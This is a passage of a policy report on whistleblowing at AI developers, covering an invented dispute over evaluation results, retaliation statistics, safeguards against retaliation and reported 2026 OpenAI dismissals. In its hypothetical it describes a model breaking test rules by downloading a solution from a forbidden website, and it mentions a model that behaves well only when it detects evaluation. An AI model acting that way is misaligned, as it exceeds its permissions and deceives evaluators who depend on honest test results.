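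Finally, the duty executive gives written answers to the questions about facts, reasoning and acceptable risk, and attaches any minority opinion from the panel. The engineer or the head of testing can appeal to the safety committee.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 (Thursday) | The pause begins; the engineer and the head of testing each write a page |
| 4 (Friday) | The evaluators receive the logs; the whistleblower returns the list, and the committee picks the third member |
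| 7 (Monday) | Both sides accept the joint sheet and the rules; an administrator then releases the results of the runs repeated during the pause |
| 7–11 | The panel runs the monitor over the saved records, reads a sample and interviews all six people who can read the logs |
| 14 (Monday) | The panel sends its interim finding to both sides |
| 16 (Wednesday) | Comments are due |
| 17 (Thursday) | The panel delivers its final report |
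| 18 (Friday) | The duty executive issues a reasoned decision |
| 21 (Monday) | Last day to appeal |
| 23 (Wednesday) | The safety committee decides any appeal |
| **24 (Thursday)** | **Earliest release** |

Suppose the panel finds two runs in which the model downloaded part of a solution from a website that the test rules forbade it to use. Without these runs, the scores get slightly worse but stay within the framework's limit. The head of testing was wrong that the monitor could not affect the scores, but right that the scores would support a release. The engineer on the panel, unlike the two evaluators, wants to repeat all the tests because the monitor may have missed other cases.

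The duty executive decides to release on day 24, explains in writing why two cases do not justify a full repeat, and requires the company to correct the false sentence and disclose both runs in the safety report. The whistleblower may think this is too lenient, but can now appeal against a specific reason.

### If the experts still disagree

Experts will often still disagree after a panel has finished, as they do here. That is a problem only if the company expects a unanimous answer. The panel can still establish which facts both sides accept, discard their bad arguments and tell the decision-maker exactly what remains uncertain. The head of testing and the engineer at first disagreed about whether the scores meant anything. By day 17, their disagreement has narrowed to how many cases a monitor might miss.

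The company cannot test some claims within two weeks, such as a whistleblower's claim that the next model will learn to behave well only when it detects an evaluation. For these, the panel can set out the best argument on each side and name the evidence that would favour either. The decision then has to rest on who bears the burden of proof, which will sometimes delay a model that was safe.

Executives may also object that panels are too slow, and the NRC's old schedule supports them. It allowed 135 business days, which would end on day 189 if counted from the Monday of the engineer's report. But 60 of those business days were for screening, attempts to settle, choosing a panel and deciding what to do with its report. Under the NRC's new goals, the same case would end between day 15 and day 29, so only the faster end would fit the release date. A developer can move faster than the NRC by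 choosing evaluators in advance, limiting the panel to a few written claims and freeing its members from other work.

Waiting will occasionally be dangerous, for instance if the new model fixes a serious security flaw in the current one. The NRC allows managers to sign a disputed draft before the review ends if they have a "compelling reason", and Harrison recommended that they first consult the head of the office that runs the process. A developer could set stricter terms for an early release by requiring the safety committee's written consent and a deadline for the panel to finish its review.

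## How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and how to read the figures

By day 24 in the invented case, the company has dealt with the test scores, but the engineer still works with people who lost three days because of the report. To plan protection, the company needs some idea of how likely someone is to retaliate against the engineer. Published estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation range from about 4% to 82%.

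Most of these figures were probably reported honestly. Each is a base rate, the share of a defined group that experienced retaliation. The groups differ enormously, and so do the definitions of retaliation, which range from losing a job to feeling stressed.

### Several rates from one survey

For *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed about 72,000 of them in 2010, and 58% replied. About 11% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. Roughly two-thirds of those told somebody, though some told only a colleague or a relative. Of those who told somebody, 43% said others had identified them as the source.

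Depending on who and what one counts, the same answers give very different rates:

| Who counts | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All employees who replied | a reprisal or a threat of one | about 1% |
| Everyone who spoke up | a reprisal or a threat of one | about 15% |
| Identified whistleblowers | a reprisal | 22% |
| Identified whistleblowers | a reprisal or a threat of one | 36% |
| Identified whistleblowers | any bad reaction, such as an unhappy boss | about half |

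(The 15% is an estimate. It assumes that nobody retaliated against people who stayed unidentified.)

The rows on identified whistleblowers are the relevant ones for our engineer, because only six people could have written the report. Among employees who described a reprisal or a threat, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, and half had received a poor appraisal.

The survey went only to current employees, so it missed most of the people whose agencies had fired them, which pushes its rates down. MSPB found it odd that 9% of those who described a reprisal or threat said they had been fired, since they could be in the sample only if the government had taken them back. The NRC's survey of its dissenters had the same problem because it reached only those still at the agency.

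Surveys can also overcount retaliation. An employee who misses a promotion after reporting something may blame the report when the real reason was a stronger candidate. A survey cannot distinguish such cases from actual retaliation, because it records only the employee's account.

The rate of reprisal against identified federal whistleblowers changed little between 1992 (19%) and 2010 (22%), although Congress strengthened the law in 1994. The difference is within the margin of error. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that in 1980, 55% of identified whistleblowers said nothing had happened to them and 11% said managers had given them credit. The share who said nothing had happened was 37% in 1992 and 44% in 2010.

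Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* reports that perceptions of reprisal rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These figures appear to be the share of all employees who thought that reprisals were happening, whether or not they had ever reported anything themselves. They may reflect morale, but they don't measure a whistleblower's risk of retaliation.

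### The Australian studies

The largest body of research is Whistling While They Work, a series of studies led by A. J. Brown of Griffith University. For the first study, in 2006 and 2007, researchers sent surveys to about 23,000 public servants in 118 agencies, and 7,663 replied. Of the whistleblowers, 22% said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly (Crime and Corruption Commission of Queensland, 2007). Brown called this much lower than expected.

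Smith and Brown (2008), in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, report that the share of whistleblowers who complained of bad treatment by management ranged from close to zero in some agencies to 46% in others. A company that relies on the average for its sector could therefore badly misjudge how often its own whistleblowers are mistreated.

In the same project, the researchers also questioned a self-selected group of whistleblowers who had answered a call for volunteers. They had generally fared worse than the whistleblowers in the general survey. Smith and Brown point out that people for whom the episode no longer mattered much were less likely to volunteer.

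*Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) summarises the second study, which covered 46 public and private organisations and 17,778 people, of whom 5,055 had reported wrongdoing. This time, 42% of the whistleblowers said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

To check whether whistleblowers exaggerate, the researchers also asked managers and compliance staff about cases they had handled or knew of. They judged that the whistleblower had been treated badly in 34% of those cases. The two groups weren't describing the same cases, so the eight-point gap between their figures doesn't measure exaggeration. But it is hard to dismiss the problem as hurt feelings when managers and compliance staff also report it this often.

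Brown also gives a much higher figure, about 82%, for whistleblowers who suffered at least one repercussion. Most of these repercussions were informal, such as stress, isolation or work that suffered because the report took up so much time. About 49% of whistleblowers had a formal one, such as a poor appraisal or a lost promotion. Stress can be serious, and a company should try to reduce it. But a stressful investigation is not retaliation, so quoting 82% as a retaliation rate misreads the study.

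IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, writes that mistreatment of public-sector whistleblowers "appears to have changed little" since the first study, although the reported rate of bad treatment rose from 22% to 42% in a decade. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second study covered different organisations, including private ones, and counted people who had reported only a workplace grievance, such as bullying. Brown warns that the sample was probably not representative either, since most of the organisations already had a strong interest in whistleblowing. Such a sample would normally understate bad treatment.

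### A rise that is partly a change of method

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit with corporate members, has surveyed employees about misconduct since 1994. Its retaliation figures are the ones most likely to turn up in a compliance officer's slides:

| Year of survey | US employees who reported misconduct and perceived retaliation |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 12% |
| 2009 | 15% |
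| 2011 | 22% |
| 2013 | 21% |
| 2017 | 44% |
| 2020 | 79%, later 66% |
| 2023 | 49% |

The early figures come from IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012) and *Study into US business ethics finds mix of improving and worsening factors*, and from the Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2014). ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the doubling to 44% in its headline.

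It is hard to believe that the rate of retaliation at American companies rose more than sixfold in 13 years and then fell sharply in three, as the survey figures imply. In an article on the 2020 result, ECI acknowledges that it had asked the question differently, and also suggests that employees now recognise more behaviour as retaliation. The survey method also changed. In 2013 about a quarter of respondents answered by telephone, and the Ethics Resource Center noted that telephone and online answers tended to differ. By 2020 the survey was entirely online, which may explain some of the increase.

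Even the figure for a single year has changed. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) gives a retaliation rate of 66% for 2020, where the earlier article gave 79%. The newer report covers only for-profit businesses, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if every whistleblower outside business suffered retaliation, they would have to make up 38% of all whistleblowers to raise the overall rate from 66% to 79%. ECI presumably changed something else as well.

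The 2023 figure of 49% includes any negative treatment that employees attributed to their report. The most common forms were being ignored by colleagues (25%) or by a supervisor (24%). Such treatment can make work miserable, and in a research team that depends on conversation it may do more damage than a poor appraisal. But this measure is broader than MSPB's "actual reprisal", so the 49% and 22% figures don't necessarily conflict.

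### Starting from people who are already known

The most alarming figures come from studies that start with known whistleblowers and look back at what happened to them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of these frauds, and concealed their identity in 37% of those cases. In 82% of the remaining cases, the employee was fired, quit under duress, or had their job changed significantly.

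That percentage comes from about 14 of 17 people, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 96%. These employees had also exposed major frauds at the top of large companies, where executives faced ruin or prison. If an accountant reports a false invoice and the finance director promptly corrects it, the accountant never enters the sample because there is no public fraud.

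Dyck and colleagues argue that their figures understate how much people risk by speaking up, because those who expected the worst would have kept quiet. They have a point about those people. But for a developer asking what happens to employees who do report, the accountants who reported and are missing from the sample matter more. Counting them would bring the true retaliation rate well below 82%.

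Rothschild and Miethe (1999), in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation*, found that 69% of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or been forced to retire, and 64% said that employers had blacklisted them. They concluded that retaliation was most severe when the information was most significant. The sample was made up of people researchers could identify as whistleblowers, rather than a random selection of people who had reported something. Employees whose managers welcome their reports rarely become known as whistleblowers, so the study is poor evidence of how common such retaliation is, though it is good evidence of how bad the experience can be.

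Figures from charities need similar care. *Half of whistleblowers sacked or resign* (Hinks, 2015) reports that Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, found reprisals in eight out of ten cases. If the cases came from people who had asked the charity for advice, many would have called because they were already in trouble.

### Counting too early

The lowest figure in the range comes from England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians, NHS staff whom colleagues can approach with concerns. In the year to March 2024, guardians recorded about 32,000 cases and noted "detriment", meaning disadvantageous or demeaning treatment as a result of speaking up, in about 4% of them.

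This is far below every survey of whistleblowers, mainly because a guardian typically records detriment that the person has already suffered by the time they report, perhaps after first raising the concern with a manager. If a manager cuts that person's shifts three months later, the figure changes only if the person comes back and the guardian updates the record. Some of the people who have suffered most may have left, or no longer trust anyone at the hospital. The cases also include many everyday concerns about staffing and behaviour, which threaten nobody powerful. So 4% is best read as the share of cases in which detriment was already known.

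| Source | Group | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS guardians, 2023–24 | people who took a concern to a guardian | detriment that the guardian knew of | 4% |
| MSPB, 2010 | identified federal whistleblowers still in their jobs | reprisal (or a threat) | 22% (36%) |
| First Australian study | public servants who reported wrongdoing | bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 22% |
| Second Australian study | people who reported wrongdoing in 46 organisations | bad treatment, according to whistleblowers | 42% |
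| Second Australian study | cases known to managers and compliance staff | bad treatment, according to those staff | 34% |
| Second Australian study | people who reported wrongdoing in 46 organisations | any repercussion, including stress | 82% |
| ECI, 2023 | US business employees who reported misconduct | any negative treatment they blamed on the report | 49% |
| Rothschild and Miethe | known whistleblowers | loss of the job or forced retirement | 69% |
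| Dyck and colleagues | named employees in major fraud cases | dismissal, forced resignation or changed duties | 82% |

The two figures of 82% have almost nothing in common.

### How many retaliation complaints succeed

Whistleblowers very rarely prove retaliation to an official, a stricter test that an executive might prefer to a survey.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of American public companies who report fraud. They complain first to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and can then take the case to an administrative judge. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that in the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those the judges decided.

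Moberly found that officials rejected many complaints on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline or an employer that the law did not cover, without deciding whether anyone had retaliated. The 96% were therefore not necessarily unfounded. OSHA also seems to have demanded more proof than the law required. The legal test was as favourable to employees as the one in SB 53. California's AI workers will take their claims to court rather than to OSHA, but OSHA's record is a reason not to expect too much from a well-drafted test.

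In the early 2020s, OSHA upheld only about one or two in a hundred complaints across all the whistleblower laws it enforces. Roughly a quarter ended in a settlement, and some of the employees who settled received a substantial payment. The share upheld therefore understates how often a complaint achieves something. A settlement doesn't prove retaliation, though, because companies also settle weak cases to save legal fees.

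Most whistleblowers who feel retaliated against never file such a complaint. Of the federal employees who described a reprisal or threat to MSPB in 2010, 26% took no action, only 9% went to the Office of Special Counsel, and 4% went to MSPB. A developer can therefore infer very little about how it treats whistleblowers from never having lost a retaliation case.

### A sixfold risk that the figures do not show

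In its comments on Anthropic's policy, AIWI cites two figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips that lead to successful cases. About 75% of successful whistleblowers, and 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases, had first reported internally. AIWI uses the figures to argue that outsiders should care whether internal channels are safe. Because the figures describe different groups, they don't establish that reporting internally is about six times as dangerous as going straight to the SEC.

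To see where the six comes from, imagine 1,000 whistleblowers, of whom 100 suffer retaliation, and apply both percentages to them:

| | Reported internally first | Went straight to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | 750 | 250 |
| Victims of retaliation | 95 | 5 |
| Apparent risk | 12.7% | 2.0% |

Dividing 12.7 by 2.0 gives a relative risk of 6.3. The choice of 100 victims does not affect this ratio, because any other number would change both rates by the same factor.

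The calculation would be sound if the victims came from the 1,000 whistleblowers in the top row, but they don't. The 75% describes people whose tips succeeded. The 95% describes people in retaliation cases, whose tips may have gone nowhere. To compare the risks, one would need the share of internal reporting among everyone who could have become a victim, and nobody knows that number. The result depends heavily on it:

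| True share who reported internally first | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 95% | 1.0 |
| 97% | 0.6 |

If the true share is 95%, internal reporting carries no extra risk at all. At 97%, it looks safer than going to the SEC.

The share is probably well above 75%. Most employees who report a problem tell a manager, and those whose manager fixes it have no reason to contact the SEC, so they appear in neither sample. Retaliation can also prompt people to go to the SEC. Someone may report internally, lose their job, and only then call a lawyer. The records would then contain a large share of the internal reports that went badly and hardly any of those that went well.

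Internal reporting could still plausibly carry some extra risk, because the SEC keeps its sources confidential and a company can't retaliate against somebody it doesn't know about. If that is the reason, the danger comes from being identified, and an anonymous internal channel that really protects names could remove part of it.

### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that 20% to 40% of internal whistleblowers whose identity is known or easy to guess suffer treatment they regard as retaliation. The lower end is based on the first Australian study and MSPB's figure for actual reprisals. The upper end is based on MSPB's figure that includes threats and on the second Australian study, in which the managers' own estimate was 34%.

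This range is a judgement rather than a statistical interval. The surveys miss some people who lost their jobs, which lowers the figures, and include some who blame their whistleblowing for a setback with another cause, which raises them. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out exactly. ECI's 49% is above the range, mostly because it counts milder treatment and perhaps partly because of how ECI finds its respondents.

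Nobody has a good estimate for dismissal alone. Combining MSPB's percentages suggests about 3% of identified federal whistleblowers had been fired, but this is a minimum because it includes only those who returned to federal employment. Surveys of the general population avoid that problem. Waatea News' *Whistleblowers Paying the Price as Ombudsman Survey Exposes Workplace Retaliation* reports that about a third of people in New Zealand who reported serious wrongdoing in the past year said they had lost their job as a result.

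That figure is too high to ignore, but it probably rests on few answers. The New Zealand Ombudsman found that 24% of people had witnessed serious wrongdoing and that 37% of those had made a disclosure, or 9% of everyone asked. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 90 would have made a disclosure, and a third of them would be about 30.

### What raises the risk

Brown used regression analysis, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, to find what predicts bad treatment by management. The strongest predictors were the seniority of the alleged wrongdoer and the extent of confidentiality, both in whistleblowers' answers and in those of the people who handled their cases. Whistleblowers were also treated worse when their reports mixed a matter of public interest with a personal grievance. Managers and compliance staff said that 54% of these whistleblowers were treated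 badly. Together, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation in treatment, so a company can't use them to predict which individual will suffer.

Whistleblowers fared better when several people reported the same problem, although the managers' accounts did not confirm this. According to Smith and Brown, a whistleblower whose claim is not formally substantiated by the investigation runs a much greater risk of reprisals. This seems to conflict with Rothschild and Miethe's finding that the most significant disclosures drew the worst retaliation. Both could be true if an organisation has the strongest motive to punish whistleblowers whose accurate disclosures threaten it, but finds it easiest to punish those who seem to be wrong.

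Retaliation is also more common among people who use certain channels. In a 2012 report that ECI cites, 17% of employees who first went to their supervisor suffered retaliation, compared with 40% of those who first used a hotline. The rate was 12% among people who reported to one place and 80% among those who reported to six. People tend to use a hotline when their supervisor is the problem, so it would be a mistake to tell staff to avoid it on this evidence. Similarly, people go to a sixth place because the first five did nothing or because somebody has already punished them.

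Our engineer has several of these risk factors. The report accuses the head of testing, only five other people could have written it, and nobody else has backed it. The panel substantiated much of the report, which should help, but the company would be wise to plan for a risk at the upper end of the range or somewhat above it.

### What nobody knows about AI developers

There is no base rate for retaliation against whistleblowers at AI developers. AIWI searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70, of which it has published 22. It notes that outcomes vary and are not always negative, since some whistleblowers founded organisations or continued to work in the field. But the collection includes only cases that became known. Nobody knows how many others at the same companies raised a concern and were treated well, or how many left without saying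 anything. Press reports of dismissals have the same limitation.

It isn't clear whether AI whistleblowers should face a higher or lower risk of retaliation than those in other fields. A skilled AI researcher can probably find another job more easily than a nurse or a civil servant, which makes dismissal less frightening. But safety teams are small, so anonymity is hard to keep, and a researcher who is left out of the next project may lose access to the only models worth studying.

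Only the developers could fill the gap, and they would need to do so carefully. Suppose a company announces that it has handled ten safety reports and knows of no retaliation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one whistleblower is unharmed is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all ten are is (1 − *p*)^10. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the company's record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

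(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true rate could therefore be as high as 26%. If this company had the same 22% rate of retaliation as the Australian public service in the first study, it would still have about an 8% chance of no retaliation after ten reports.

| Reports with no retaliation | Highest rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
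| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The table assumes that the whistleblowers' outcomes are independent and that the company knows about every case of retaliation. The second assumption is optimistic, since companies rarely record why an engineer was left off a team. If the company notices only half of the cases, the ceiling after ten reports is 52%.

The invented developer, with 3,000 staff, might receive about ten safety reports a year. It would need six years without any retaliation to show that its retaliation rate was below 5%. Several developers could gather enough reports sooner by pooling their records, if they first agreed on what counts as retaliation and let someone outside the companies ask the whistleblowers whether they had experienced it.

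## Preventing and detecting retaliation

The hypothetical developer would need years to measure its retaliation rate, so it has to check each decision about the engineer as managers make it. Over the next two years, the engineer will receive two appraisals and two bonuses, and managers will decide which models the engineer works on and how much computing time the engineer gets. A manager who resents the three lost days could use any of these decisions to harm the engineer without mentioning the report.

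### What the fear of losing a job does to reporting

Protection also affects how many problems a company hears about. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied complaints that American workers made to OSHA about unsafe workplaces. States set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times, so the cost of losing a job varies by state and year. Workers complained more when benefits rose.

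Higher benefits apparently changed what people did, even though they only make it easier to pay the rent after being fired and do not prevent the firing. The study covers reports to a government agency, though, and a few hundred dollars a week would mean little to an AI researcher, who usually has far more to lose in unvested shares (shares the company has promised, but which employees forfeit if they leave too early). A developer that wants to hear about problems could promise to keep a whistleblower's shares vesting while someone reviews a dismissal, and to restore them if the reviewer finds retaliation.

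### Checks before a decision takes effect

After a dismissal, outsiders can rarely tell whether the stated reason is real or a pretext. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". By then both sides had taken public positions that they could not easily abandon.

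A developer should have an outsider review any adverse decision about a recent whistleblower before it takes effect. "Recent" could mean within 24 months of the report, and "adverse" should include a poor appraisal or removal from a project as well as dismissal. The reviewer, perhaps an employment lawyer or a retired judge on retainer, reads the manager's written reasons and checks whether the problem existed before the report, whether other people received the same treatment for the same conduct, and whether anyone named in the disclosure influenced the decision. If the reviewer objects and the manager insists, the board's safety committee decides.

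The manager has to write down the reasons for a decision at the time. Otherwise, a manager who drops the engineer from a team in May can come up with a better explanation in November, when a lawyer asks for one.

For serious penalties, the company can also have a manager from another division, who does not know about the disclosure, read a file on the alleged misconduct and choose the penalty. That manager won't be acting out of revenge, but the head of testing could still have supplied a slanted file. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to an employee's military service, the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor brings about a dismissal that somebody else decides. So the outside reviewer, who does know about the disclosure, has to check where the file came from.

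The engineer is anonymous, so the company doesn't know whose name to mark in the personnel system. Even if it did, marking the name would reveal it to the personnel staff. The company can instead apply the review to all six people who can read the logs. This takes a little more work and protects five people who may not need it.

If the engineer later complains of retaliation, Compliance or, better, an outside lawyer should investigate, rather than the manager or personnel staff. Personnel staff often advise managers on how to discipline someone, so they would be checking their own advice.

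### Finding damage that nobody announces

Some retaliation happens without a decision that a reviewer could block. An engineer may stop getting invitations to meetings, or wait longer for computing time. Compliance can look for this by recording the whistleblower's position at work on the day of the report and checking later for changes.

| What to check | Compare with | Ask for an explanation if |
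|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | the person's last two appraisals | it falls by a grade |
| Bonus and new shares | peers with the same appraisal | they are more than 10% below the median |
| Projects | the team's plans before the report | somebody else has taken the person's place |
| Computing access | the person's earlier share of the team's use | it falls by a third |
| Share sales | staff of similar seniority | the company leaves the person out |

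The thresholds are arbitrary, but the company should set them in advance. The last row matters at private companies, where staff can often sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. If the report was anonymous, Compliance can run the same checks on all six people who read the log.

OpenAI's check-in after 30 to 45 days usually comes too early to catch retaliation through a smaller bonus. Monitoring for 12 months covers about one round of appraisals and pay decisions. Monitoring for 24 months is safer because a manager can wait until the second round to retaliate.

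One disappointing bonus proves very little, but a group of cases can be more informative. Suppose Compliance checks whether each of ten past whistleblowers has since had a smaller pay rise than the median peer. If reporting made no difference, each person would have about a 50% chance of falling below the median. The chance that at least nine of the ten would do so is about 1%, and the chance that at least eight would is about 5%. A company that finds nine should suspect retaliation, even if every manager has a plausible explanation.

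### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang was a program manager.

The events seem to have begun with a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI started an inquiry after a September article said that the design of its new model, Astra, improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. That month, its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked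 to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI found disappearing messages switched on in the whistleblowers' chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal says only that "some of them" had been messaging him. Greenblatt was one of the Hugging Face investigators, so at least Korbak had a legitimate reason for some contact with him, though not necessarily on every subject.

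OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, Forlini reports, but did not give specifics. In a 9 October post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said it had dismissed them after a "thorough investigation". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company had some reason to be nervous about security, because a few weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met.

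The researchers deny misconduct, and each describes a different conversation with the company. The table combines their statements as Forlini, ABC News and Koch report them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR (told verbally, not in writing) | Talking to METR was his job |
| **Balesni** | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
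| **Wang** | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking their concerns about Astra to the press or having any improper contact with METR. They also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Much of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI, who they say are now afraid to speak.

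Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that the letter contains 11 sets of questions, including what the three shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. It also mentions earlier warnings to executives about monitoring. The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November. Compelling a reply would take a subpoena. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and no lawsuit or outside review of the dismissals seems to have become public.

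Koch, an advocate for AI whistleblowers, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence of the motive because the security team had already questioned the researchers in September.

### What would settle the dispute

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI overlooks when less troublesome people break it. In cases like this, the test under SB 53 is whether the company would have acted the same way without the report.

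SB 53 may not apply, though. It protects disclosures to the California attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate or correct the problem. Messages to Greenblatt, an outside evaluator, would therefore probably not qualify. What the researchers told their superiors about monitoring might, if it met one of the law's two grounds. A court would then have to decide whether those internal disclosures or the messages to Greenblatt had led to the dismissals.

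An outsider could decide the dispute with records that OpenAI should mostly have:

| Question | Records | Would favour OpenAI | Would favour the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the rule? | policies in force before September; Korbak's instructions for dealing with METR | a clear ban on these subjects or channels | no rule, or permission |
| What left the company? | surviving messages, shared files, download logs | design secrets the recipients were not entitled to | redacted material, or facts they already had |
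| What happened with the email? | mail logs; Wang's request to IT and her report | repeated or lengthy reading | one email, reported within minutes |
| Why these three? | the document that opened the inquiry; a list of everyone who knew the design | the same checks for everybody on the list | an inquiry that started with their views |
| What happened to others? | earlier breaches of the same rules | dismissals | warnings |
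| What did the decision-makers discuss? | notes and messages from September | only the breaches | irritation at their campaigning |

The loss of the disappearing messages hurts both sides, because they may have contained proof of a leak or proof that there wasn't one. Turning on disappearing messages is weak evidence of guilt, since many people who care about security do it out of habit. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had told staff to keep records of their contacts with evaluators.

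The reviewer could be a retired judge, chosen jointly by the researchers and the board's Safety and Security Committee and paid a fixed fee. The judge would read the records at OpenAI's offices and interview the security team, the head of safety, METR, Greenblatt and the researchers. The judge should make three findings rather than one, because opening an email is unrelated to talking to METR, and Wang's case could have a different outcome from Korbak's.

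OpenAI would need to publish only a few pages to state whether each alleged breach happened, what the usual penalty is, and whether the researcher's safety work contributed to the dismissal. It could remove secrets on the same terms as in the Hugging Face inquiry. Privacy is normally a good reason to withhold disciplinary records, and OpenAI might raise it, but these three have already told the public what they were accused of and could consent to the release of the rest.

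### How to look for a leak without hunting a whistleblower

Developers need to be able to investigate leaks, since some of what their staff know would be valuable to competitors or foreign governments. Suppose, six weeks after the release in the invented case, a news site publishes a story saying the developer ran risky tests without a monitor. Executives want to know who told the site, and everybody suspects whoever filed the report.

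Before anyone names a suspect, an outside lawyer opens the inquiry with a memo on what information got out and who could have known it. The article mentions that two of 300 runs broke the rules. That figure first appeared in the panel's final report, which went to 19 people, so the inquiry starts with all 19 recipients and treats them alike. The lawyer knows that six of them could have written the original report, but doesn't tell the security team.

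The security team should search company devices and accounts first, and personal phones only as a last resort. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for access to personal messages, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. A request like the one OpenAI reportedly made may therefore be lawful, but it could still frighten people who hear about it. If the lawyer agrees that a phone is necessary, an outside examiner should search it only for the leaked details and withhold from the company any messages to regulators, lawyers or the whistleblowing channel. The company must keep working on the safety problem whatever the inquiry finds.

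Suppose the search finds no leak by the engineer, but shows that they sent test logs to a personal email account the night before filing the report. That is a breach, even if the engineer was afraid that somebody would delete the logs. The outside reviewer finds that two other employees did the same in the past two years and received written warnings. The company may give the engineer a written warning too, but may not dismiss the engineer.

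This procedure cannot help when the leak and the disclosure are the same act. For example, an employee might tell an evaluator about a secret design because it makes a model harder to monitor, which is close to what OpenAI seems to have suspected. The company has to decide beforehand which evaluators staff may talk to, on what subjects, and through which channel. It should also keep a complete record of the messages, which would protect an honest employee at least as well as it protects the company.

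OpenAI had some warning that this boundary was unclear. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal reports that he disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### A chief executive looks for the author: Barclays

In June 2016, the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior banker it had recently hired and the part its chief executive, Jes Staley, had played in the hiring. Staley had known the banker for years. He asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the letters, but colleagues told him that this was inappropriate. In July he tried again, wrongly believing that he was now free to do so. Security staff obtained help from an American law enforcement agency but did not find the author. The board learned of the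 search early in 2017, after another employee raised it.

Britain's two financial regulators fined Staley £642,430 in May 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. The regulators also made the bank report to them every year on how it handles whistleblowing. New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million.

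These remedies made a chief executive pay personally, which is rare, and gave regulators regular information about the bank's whistleblowing system. It is hard to say whether they made staff feel safer. They came too late to protect the whistleblower, who stayed anonymous mainly because the search for their identity failed.

A stricter rule for the security team might have worked better. Nobody criticised in a disclosure should be able to order a search for its author, and security staff should refuse such an order unless someone independent has approved it in writing. The Barclays case is only partly comparable to OpenAI's, because the letters to Barclays gave no secrets to outsiders and so there was no leak to investigate.

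### Outsiders watch how managers treat concerns: Millstone

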